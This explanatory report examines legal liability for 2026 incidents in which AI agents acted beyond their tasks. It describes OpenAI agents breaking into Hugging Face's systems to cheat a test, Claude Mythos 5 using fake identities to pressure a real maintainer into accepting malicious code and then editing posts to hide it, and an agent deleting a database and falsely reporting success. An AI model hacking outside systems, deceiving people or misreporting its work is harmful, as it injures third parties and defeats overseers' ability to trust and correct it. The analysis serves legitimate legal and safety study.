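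Their use of AI is a more serious problem. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made its summaries too charitable. They also could not rule out that it had lied to them.

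This weakness mostly affects the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends on the model noticing and reporting such attempts. The agents' admissions that the attack was out of scope are more secure, since a charitable reader would have little reason to invent them and the investigators could check the passages they quoted.

The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the incident. As a result, it provides a lot of evidence about the agents, which no prosecutor can charge, and much less about the people at OpenAI.

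### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Act applies to "whoever" does this, and in federal statutes that word covers people and organisations but not programs. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

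"Without authorization" is the easier requirement. Anyone may visit Hugging Face's public pages, but only Hugging Face could permit entry to its private systems, and it had not. OpenAI's instructions to its agents are irrelevant here because a company cannot authorise entry to someone else's computers.

The main obstacle to a charge is the word "intentionally", which requires prosecutors to show that the defendant meant to get in. Congress replaced "knowingly" with this word in 1986, partly to protect people who accidentally get into someone else's files. The table applies the requirements to the agents, as if they could be defendants, and to OpenAI's staff.

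| Requirement | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a computer | They entered Hugging Face's servers | They started the agents, but in an environment they meant to be closed |
| Intent to get in | Hundreds of agents worked towards it | Nothing published shows that anyone wanted or expected it |
| No authorization | Hugging Face had given no permission, and some agents wrote that its systems were off limits | Hugging Face had given no permission |
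| Information obtained | Private records and files | Only through the agents |

The agents meet every requirement but are not persons, while the staff are persons but seem to lack the intent.

To get round this, Cohen and colleagues point to another provision of the Act, which covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that OpenAI may have disregarded a known risk by running a highly capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. They conclude that this makes a plausible case for liability.

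But under this provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Even the Act's provision for damage caused without any fault requires intentional access. The Act also defines "damage" as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying private records does not obviously qualify.

### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the program to attract little attention. But he underestimated how fast it would copy itself, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. A jury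 convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended the damage. The appeal court held that, under the Act as it then stood, "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. The case shows that a programmer can be guilty of harm done by a program that has escaped his control.

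The Morris case helps a prosecutor of OpenAI less than it first appears to. Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no right to use, and only the scale of the damage surprised him. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff did not want their agents to enter any outside computer. The same distinction applies to *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite. The court let a claim go ahead over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage to a car's system, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

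*Morris* would fit much better if OpenAI had told its agents to break into outside companies and the agents had caused more damage than the company expected.

### Was the test reckless?

Recklessness may still matter in a civil claim or under some future law, and there is evidence on both sides. The strongest evidence against OpenAI comes from before the test. Wijk and colleagues report that agents gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI system on 26 June. Agents' heavy use of that system caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it dealt with the weakness, and approved new experiments on 7 July. Its staff therefore had recent evidence that agents might take over systems they had no permission to control.

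In OpenAI's defence, its staff also stopped work, fixed a fault and moved to a fresh copy of the system. If they believed that they had removed the risk, they were not reckless. The agents' escape also depended on a flaw that nobody had known about. The safeguards that OpenAI switched off were filters that block hacking, and a test of hacking ability with them on would mainly have measured the filters.

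A prosecutor could reply that switching off the filters made the remaining barriers more important. Recklessness also doesn't require someone to foresee exactly how things will go wrong. The driver with epilepsy doesn't know when or where a seizure will come. If staff knew that agents were likely to look for a way out, it would matter little that they didn't know which one the agents would find. The evidence of what staff knew would be in emails, risk assessments and conversations inside OpenAI. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to keep such records, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defence.

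Common practice could also influence a jury. Anthropic's incidents suggest that OpenAI was not the only developer whose containment failed, which makes OpenAI's conduct look less like a gross deviation from what others do. But they also make the risk much harder for any developer to deny after July 2026. Mishcon de Reya expects that the next company in this position will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

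Hugging Face could in principle also sue under the Act, which lets victims of a violation claim compensation. But it would have to prove a violation, including intent, and it could not use the Act to sue over negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence claim would avoid both problems, because it would require only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

### The position in England

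English law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function with the intention of gaining access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya points out that nobody at OpenAI appears to have had that intention.

Section 3 of the same Act does cover someone who is reckless about whether an unauthorised act will impair a computer or hinder access to its data, but the person must also know that the act is unauthorised. As in the American statute, recklessness about the consequences is enough only if the underlying act is a more deliberate wrong. OpenAI's staff were entitled to start a test on their own machines, so a prosecutor would have to identify some other act that they knew was unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether it should be a crime to negligently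 or recklessly release a system that can cause this kind of harm, an idea that resembles proposals for new corporate offences.

### The lawsuits so far

No prosecutor seems to have brought criminal charges over the attack by early December 2026, although President Trump had signed an order in June telling federal prosecutors to prioritize cases of illegal computer access using AI. State officials have opened inquiries, and plaintiffs have filed two civil suits.

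Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first suit in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the suit seeks no damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. It says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

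LASST relies on California's own computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. The words about causing access make it easier to connect OpenAI to what its agents did. A recent California statute also prevents a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff still has to prove knowledge.

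The complaint alleges knowledge at two levels. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST claims that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access, with actual knowledge or in willful blindness. The transcripts strongly support the first claim, but its legal effect is uncertain. Establishing the second, which would have a clear legal effect, requires evidence about the employees or officers themselves. American courts generally find willful blindness only if someone believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, which is a stricter standard than recklessness.

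LASST has another argument, which a court could accept without deciding what anybody knew about the break-in. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones, and LASST argues that it is unfair to make other people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reports that Bonta called OpenAI's conduct a "public nuisance" and asked for financial penalties and changes to its practices. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. That knowledge should be easier to prove than knowledge of the intrusion, because OpenAI knew it was running the test and that the filters were off. The dispute will be about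 how dangerous its staff believed the test was. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for problems that other major AI companies also face.

### If the agents' knowledge counted

The legal position would change considerably if courts treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's own, as they already do with employees' knowledge. If an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, a federal court can treat the employee's intent as the company's and convict the company.

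On that basis, prosecutors would not need the recklessness provision. They could use the transcripts to show that agents meant to enter Hugging Face's systems and knew they were off limits. OpenAI's precautions would mainly affect the size of the fine. The agent that declined to take part would make no difference, because one guilty employee is enough. OpenAI would also have known about the intrusion from 11 July, so any legal time limit for reporting it might have started then.

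OpenAI could still argue in its defence that the attack was outside the agents' job, but this might fail because American courts have convicted companies whose employees disobeyed instructions. A better argument is that the agents were not acting for OpenAI's benefit, since they were trying to cheat its own test, much like an employee who burgles another firm to defraud his employer. Prosecutors could answer that OpenAI had told the agents to get a high score, but a false score was of no use to the company.

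Treating the knowledge as belonging only to the agents would change less. If the agents could commit the crime themselves, OpenAI staff might be accessories, but only if they had known about the crime or meant to help with it, so prosecutors would still have to prove what the staff knew or intended.

Counting agents' knowledge as the company's could also make that knowledge harder to discover. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. Developers would be much more reluctant if any sentence in a transcript could serve as the company's own admission. They might keep fewer records, or train their models to put less of their knowledge in writing.

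Prosecutors can already use the transcripts in a more limited way. For several days, agents wrote in OpenAI's records that they were acting outside their task. If staff suspected this and deliberately avoided reading the records, a court could treat them as having known. If nobody thought to look, that might be negligence, which would support a claim for compensation but not a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

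## The UK AI Security Institute test of July 2026: what the agent believed

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that its systems were off limits. Two weeks later, in another security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code. Its written reasoning treated the developer as a character in the exercise, but the developer was a real person with no part in the test. Someone who honestly mistakes a real person for a fictional one usually lacks the knowledge required for a crime, so responsibility here depends heavily on whether the model believed what it wrote.

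### The attack on a real project

The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Staff ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

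In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and in October UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that there had been none. But the institute also conceded in its first report that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

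The institute had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think the exercise could not be solved within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the attack, told the people affected, and promised tighter limits on internet access. There was no known loss to compensate.

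### Deception during the attack and afterwards

Mythos 5 used the fake identities to commit the wrong, as a burglar might pose as a gas engineer to get into a house. A prosecutor would treat them as part of the offence. Lying about an offence afterwards is a separate matter, and Mythos 5 did some of that too. When someone publicly challenged its proposed change, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Semafor reports that it also told people it had made an innocent mistake.

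The agent aimed this cover-up at the intended victim and other people on the project's public page, whereas the agent in the bookkeeping example misled the user who had given it the job. UK AISI's report does not mention any admission or false statement to the evaluators. Staff discovered the attack because their security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine.

The edits were deliberate and concerned a material issue, so they meet two of the *Lucas* conditions. They are weaker evidence of a guilty motive, because the agent was still trying to get its code accepted. If Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, hiding the attack was just another step in that exercise. The cover-up therefore fits an honest mistake about as well as it fits guilty knowledge.

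### The defence of mistake

Suppose an actor fires a gun at a colleague while filming. The props department has told him the gun holds blanks, but someone has loaded it with live rounds. He meant to pull the trigger, but he did not know he was shooting anybody, so he is not a murderer. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires.

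An honest mistake, even a foolish one, can defeat a charge that requires knowledge, but not a charge of negligence. An actor who suspected the rounds were live and fired anyway would be reckless. English law is similar. In *B v DPP* (2000), the House of Lords held that an honest belief need not be reasonable, although jurors are less likely to accept that a defendant really held an absurd one.

The defence would fit Mythos 5 well if it genuinely believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. England's main computer offences require the defendant to know that an act is unauthorised, and a model with that belief would presumably have thought the organisers permitted the attack. But if it knew that the maintainer was a real outsider and judged the exercise more important, it made no mistake of fact.

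The model's reasons for its belief were strikingly bad. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the institute's researchers, identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's answers when it was asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers also keep such files. In about a third of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it took dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although the year was 2026.

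Every clearly invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models from Anthropic made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task.

Someone can sincerely believe a thing because they want it to be true. A mother who lends her son the car because she can't accept that he deals drugs does not know that he will use it for a delivery, even if the neighbours do. She would lose that defence if she had been willfully blind, and she might be reckless if she had been aware of a serious risk. So it would not be enough for a prosecutor to show that Mythos 5's arguments were poor. They would have to show that it registered at some point that the maintainer might be real and carried on.

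When the record of a long run grows too large, the agent's software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The summaries in this run called real people "personas", so a later stage of the run could have inherited the mistake from an earlier one. A court would want to know what evidence the model had when the word first appeared.

### The replays

To test whether the mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues reran the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They first reworded the summary in neutral terms. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. Another AI model imitated website responses, so nothing the agent did could reach anyone. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information.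 They separately asked the model direct questions based on the same summaries.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 replays.

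The results badly weaken the moral excuse that the model mistakenly thought the maintainer was fictional. If it had attacked only for that reason, it should have attacked less often as evidence grew that the maintainer was real. Explicitly prohibiting the attack had far more effect than telling the model that someone would get hurt. This also matters to anyone running such tests, because clearer information, which would be a good remedy for an honest mistake, would not have protected the maintainer here.

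The legal defence is harder to rebut. Legal guilt depends on what a defendant believed at the time, not on what they would have done had they known the truth. A hunter who shoots a man he mistakes for a deer has not murdered him, even if he would gladly have shot him on purpose. The replays show that Mythos 5 was willing to attack someone it described as real, but they do not prove that it knew in July that the maintainer was real.

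Under English law, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime that is impossible to commit. In July the model attacked a real person but wrote that the target was imaginary. When asked about the target in the replays, which was imaginary, it said the target was real. If both statements were sincere, the harmless replay would, oddly, be closer to an attempted crime than the July attack.

It is also uncertain whether the answers show what the model was thinking as it attacked. The questions went to separate copies, and an agent may never consider those questions during a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Lawyers would usually call a driver negligent rather than reckless if he knew that the local school finished at three but sped past it at five past three without thinking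 about children.

The researchers compared seven models in these replays. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the other six often continued in circumstances where they said a real person would be harmed. The finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was still a clear gap between what Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 said and what they did.

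A broader test used 100 invented scenarios, each with a security exercise and a tempting target outside it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that target and, when it did not try, the most common explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
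| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record deserves little credit, since the model stopped only because it was blocked. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better and gave better reasons. But they also wrote far more often that the exercise might be a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The institute's researchers say they cannot tell.

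### Anthropic's own incidents

The three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July arose because its models had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, found in August, and explains that the models' instructions had described the setting as a simulation without internet access. In the institute's test, the institute had opened internet access on purpose. The defence of mistake is stronger in Anthropic's incidents, because whoever set the task supplied the false information, as the props department did in the actor's case.

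The three models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran the case with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as would be expected if it had honestly believed it had permission.

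An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into outside systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, allowing ten further actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The original stop is therefore weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it first appears.

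The third model was Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when doing so didn't threaten a plan it was carrying out.

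The replays began at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When signs of a real system were added, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A single line stating unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

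This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that 16 additions were not enough. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The institute had put its additions in a summary of past work, and by then the model had already begun its attack on the maintainer.

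In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it regretted relying "solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and "recklessness", by which it means a tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. This is broader than the legal concept, which requires awareness of the risk.

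At one point, though, Mythos 5 came close to legal recklessness. It wrote that uploading the package would be unacceptable if the public software library was real, then talked itself out of that doubt. In a later replay from that stage, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was carrying on, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers is hard to justify for an exercise, just as an actor should not fire a gun he thinks has a 5% chance of containing live rounds.

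A sincere false belief can also mislead overseers as effectively as a lie. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed this incident because they also accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulated world.

### "A severe form of dishonesty"

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day the institute's study appeared. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Whether that phrase settles the question of the model's state of mind depends on how Anthropic meant it.

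English courts decide whether conduct was dishonest in two steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). They first establish what the person actually believed about the facts, then ask whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest, given that belief. Inventing several supporters is plainly dishonest if done to fool a stranger, but not if done to fool a character in a war game. An English lawyer who called Mythos 5 dishonest would therefore already have rejected the defence of mistake.

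Anthropic could be making a weaker claim, that the model was less honest than the company had tried to train it to be. Semafor quotes Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, as saying that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The fake identities broke that rule whatever Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer. In this sense, dishonesty is a product defect, and the company that trained the model remains the obvious party to correct it.

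The word could also describe how the model reasoned about its own situation, though Anthropic's study of the July incidents found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A model that had convinced itself of what it said would be biased rather than lying.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Investigators can replay a model's act hundreds of times and examine the numbers it computes as it writes, which may reveal knowledge that never appears in its text. Courts have nothing comparable for human defendants. When the psychologist Lorne Semrau offered brain scans to show that he was telling the truth about his billing, American courts excluded them, partly because nobody knew how often the method was wrong outside the laboratory.

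Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, or 19%, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no such doubt. Similarly, when Anthropic asked whether the model's actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, but in 27% when it had read that operators would not see the answer.

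Anthropic had earlier examined Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor. Claw Times reports that when early versions misbehaved, they showed patterns of internal activity that researchers have linked to concealment, manipulation and avoiding detection. Such evidence could help prove the motive that *Lucas* requires.

However, the concealment feature may also activate when a model merely reads or writes about concealment, so its activation doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. A "this is real" signal might likewise reflect a possibility that the model considered and rejected. The tool that writes the descriptions can also produce false ones. Anthropic regards the evidence from the model's internals as inconclusive and trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more, though both may be incomplete.

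A different weakness of the replays is that their targets really were simulated. A model that ignored the researchers' additions and insisted that the maintainer was fictional would have been right. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident replays because the model suspected a simulation too often. In the broader test, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Models that suspect their conduct is being tested may, conversely, behave better than they would outside the test.

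The replays also began in the middle of an attack, with the earlier steps on record, so some of the persistence may come from a tendency to continue whatever the record contains. They mainly show what Mythos 5 tends to do, and American courts generally don't let prosecutors prove a crime by showing that the defendant is the sort of person who commits it. If courts applied the same rule to a model, 25 replays out of 25 could not by themselves prove what it knew when it attacked the real maintainer.

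## Proposals to convict and punish the AI system itself

Mythos 5 could not be convicted even with perfect evidence of what it believed, because current law recognises only people and organisations as defendants. Some criminal lawyers have proposed changing the law to allow AI systems as defendants, while others have worked out in detail how this could be done and concluded that it should not be.

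### Three models of liability

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three ways to assign guilt when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

In "perpetration via another", a person commits the crime through the system, which is an innocent instrument. The law already treats people who act through children or animals this way. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, gives the example of a dog owner who orders the dog to attack somebody and is guilty of the attack.

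The "natural and probable consequence" model covers crimes that the programmer or user did not order but should have foreseen. Hallevy's example is a robot in a motorcycle factory that mistook a worker for a threat to its task and pushed him into a machine, killing him. The model applies whether the programmer or user was careless or used the system for one crime and it committed another.

Under "direct liability", the system itself is the offender. The table applies the models to variations on the bookkeeping example.

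| Model | The deletion | The false report | Whom the court convicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetration via another | An employee with a grudge tells the agent to wipe the vets' records | The employee also tells it to report that all is well | The employee |
| Natural and probable consequence | An employee tells the agent to destroy one incriminating invoice, and it wipes the whole table | The firm uses an agent that it should know reports success without checking | The employee, or the firm if negligence is enough for the offence |
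| Direct liability | The agent runs the command after reading that it will empty the live table | The agent reads a count of zero and reports that the records are intact | The agent |

In the original example, the employee only asked the agent to remove duplicates. Nobody used the agent to commit a crime, and carelessness is not enough for most property crimes. Only direct liability could lead to a conviction, and prosecutors would still have to prove what the agent had registered before it ran the command.

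They would not need to prove this for strict liability offences. Kingston explains that, on Hallevy's view, a court could convict the program driving a car of speeding. He also asks what defences a program might have. A malfunction might resemble insanity, and a computer virus might resemble coercion or intoxication. The question of defences would also arise if one of the vets' customer records contained an attacker's hidden instruction to delete everything.

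### Crimes without a culprit

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) take direct liability seriously but reject it. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to buy items from an online marketplace for an exhibition in Switzerland. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

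Prosecutors could have charged the people behind that project. Abbott and Sarch therefore imagine a harder case, in which a university uses a carefully designed program to buy course materials. The program learns from students' online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die. Nobody intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. They call such a case a Hard AI Crime.

A case can also be hard because thousands of volunteers contributed to the software and no court could sort out who did what, or because several people each made a mistake too small to prosecute. Abbott and Sarch think it would be bad policy to criminalise every momentary lapse, because investigators would then have to search through a developer's internal affairs whenever an AI system caused harm.

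Few of the incidents described so far are hard in this sense. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest, but much of the gap there is due to the wording of the computer crime statutes. Legislators could close it without requiring courts to convict an agent, by making it an offence to test dangerous agents recklessly.

### Constructing a guilty mind

Abbott and Sarch suggest several rules that would allow a court to treat an AI system as legally culpable, without claiming that AI systems deserve moral blame.

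A court could attribute the state of mind of a developer, owner or user to the system, much as it attributes an employee's to a company. This would not help in a Hard AI Crime, where it is most needed, because no human has a guilty state of mind to attribute. In other cases, prosecutors can simply charge the human.

Legislators could also create strict liability offences that only AI systems can commit. Strict liability is usually criticised as unjust because it condemns people who were not at fault, but Abbott and Sarch doubt that software has any claim to this protection. The law would still require a voluntary act. To get around this, they suggest a statute that gives AI systems a duty to avoid certain harms, so that the offence would be a failure to act. Because convictions would not require fault, they would show little about wrongdoing, which would weaken the condemnation that is supposed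 to justify punishing the system.

Their most ambitious suggestion is to define mental states by what they do. On the theory they adopt, a defendant is culpable if its conduct shows too little regard for legally protected interests. A company that learns its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before meets this test, regardless of what anyone in the company feels. An AI system that can take account of people's interests might meet it too.

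A court would then look for the particular state of mind:

- **Purpose:** the system adjusts its behaviour to make the result more likely. A driver who means to hit a pedestrian will change course if the pedestrian moves, but a driver who merely foresees a collision will not.
- **Knowledge:** the system would say that the fact is true if asked, would change its plans if it learned otherwise, and generally behaves as if the fact were true.
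- **Recklessness:** the system is aware in the same way of a substantial risk, though not of a near certainty.

If the bookkeeping agent's first command had failed and it had looked for another way to empty the table, that would be evidence of purpose. Knowledge is harder to establish. Abbott and Sarch would attribute it to a system that showed enough of the relevant tendencies, but they do not explain what to do when its answers and conduct conflict, as Mythos 5's did in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. Trusting conduct over words, as a jury might with a human defendant, would not settle the question here, because continuing the attack is consistent both with believing that the maintainer is fictional and with knowing that he is real and not caring.

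Abbott and Sarch call this approach speculative and warn that the expert evidence could be prohibitively expensive.

### Deterrence and prevention

The value of convicting an AI system depends on what the punishment could achieve. The main purpose of punishment is usually to reduce crime, partly through deterrence. The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that deterrence works only on those who can see that their own choices resemble the ones that led to someone else's punishment. Abbott and Sarch concede that present AI systems would probably not respond in this way, but they reply that punishing a system could deter people. If a court can order the destruction of a profitable model, its developer has a reason to take more care.

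Punishing an AI system would help deter its developer, but fining the developer would also do this, without a trial of the software. The threat of punishing the system would also be weak against a developer that had already replaced it with a newer model.

A developer can retrain a model to delete less, but this is not deterrence in the ordinary sense, because it changes what the model tends to do without using a threat to give it a reason to hold back. Future models trained on reports of a conviction might become more careful, or they might only learn which behaviour gets a model withdrawn.

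Punishment can also prevent crime by reforming offenders or making it impossible for them to reoffend. Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015) reports that Hallevy thinks both purposes apply to AI. In an interview quoted in Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*, he says courts can adapt any human punishment to a robot, as they do for companies, by asking what the punishment means for that kind of offender. Imprisonment might mean taking an agent out of service for a while, and rehabilitation might mean retraining it.

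A judge would first have to decide what to take out of service. The agent that wiped the PocketOS database was one run of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that was doing unrelated work for many other customers. Ending that run would have prevented no further harm, since it would have ended anyway. Withdrawing the model would have affected every customer, including those it had served well. Retraining is more precise, but the retrained model may differ so much from the old one that it is doubtful whether the punishment would fall on the system that caused the harm.

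Prevention also doesn't require a verdict. The safeguards that Replit and Railway added after the deletions protect customers from any agent, guilty or not.

### Retribution and condemnation

Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if nobody else benefits. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that punishing machines for this reason makes no sense. He considered a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits a war crime. If its choices are its own, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer. But in his view the machine cannot be responsible either, because nothing can be responsible unless it can be punished, and punishment must involve suffering. He concluded that sending such weapons to war would be wrong.

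Abbott and Sarch answer that punishment doesn't have to hurt the one being punished. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison to further his political aims, but his sentence was still a punishment. Abbott and Sarch also suggest that an AI system might have interests in the limited sense that a plant has an interest in water, in which case shutting it down would harm those interests.

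The comparison with Breivik is weak because things could go badly for him even if he welcomed his sentence. The comparison with a plant is not much better, since pulling up a weed does not punish it. Abbott and Sarch's fallback, that a court could convict a system without punishing it, is more plausible. But a conviction without a sentence would not satisfy anyone who wants the offender to suffer.

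In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people who suffer a serious wrong look for someone who deserves punishment. As machines cause more of the harm, this search will fail more often, because the machine is not a fitting target and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher feared that the public would turn on scapegoats or lose faith in the law, though he noted that opponents of retribution might welcome the gap as a chance to move away from it. Insurance can pay for a loss when nobody was at fault, but it does not give victims anyone to punish. The vets might receive full compensation and still feel that someone should answer for the ten days they were told nothing was wrong.

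To condemn a harm is to state publicly that the victim was wronged. Christina Mulligan, a law professor, argued in *Revenge Against Robots* (2018) that victims may need to see the robot itself punished. Abbott and Sarch accept that this could benefit victims but warn that a punishment can be popular without being just. Putting machines on trial might also suggest that AI systems are members of society with the same standing as people.

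Copying is less of a problem for condemnation than for the other purposes of punishment, because a finding that a model deceives people can apply to every copy. But bodies other than courts can also make such a finding. Anthropic, for example, publicly criticised its own model's dishonesty without a prosecution. A company judging its own product is less independent than a court, so a public investigator who examines such incidents and publishes the results would be a stronger alternative.

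### Compensation

Criminal courts can order offenders to compensate their victims, but an AI agent owns nothing. Legislators could require every agent to have insurance or a fund in its name, but the money would still come from the people who make or use agents. Victims would be just as well off claiming against those people or their insurer.

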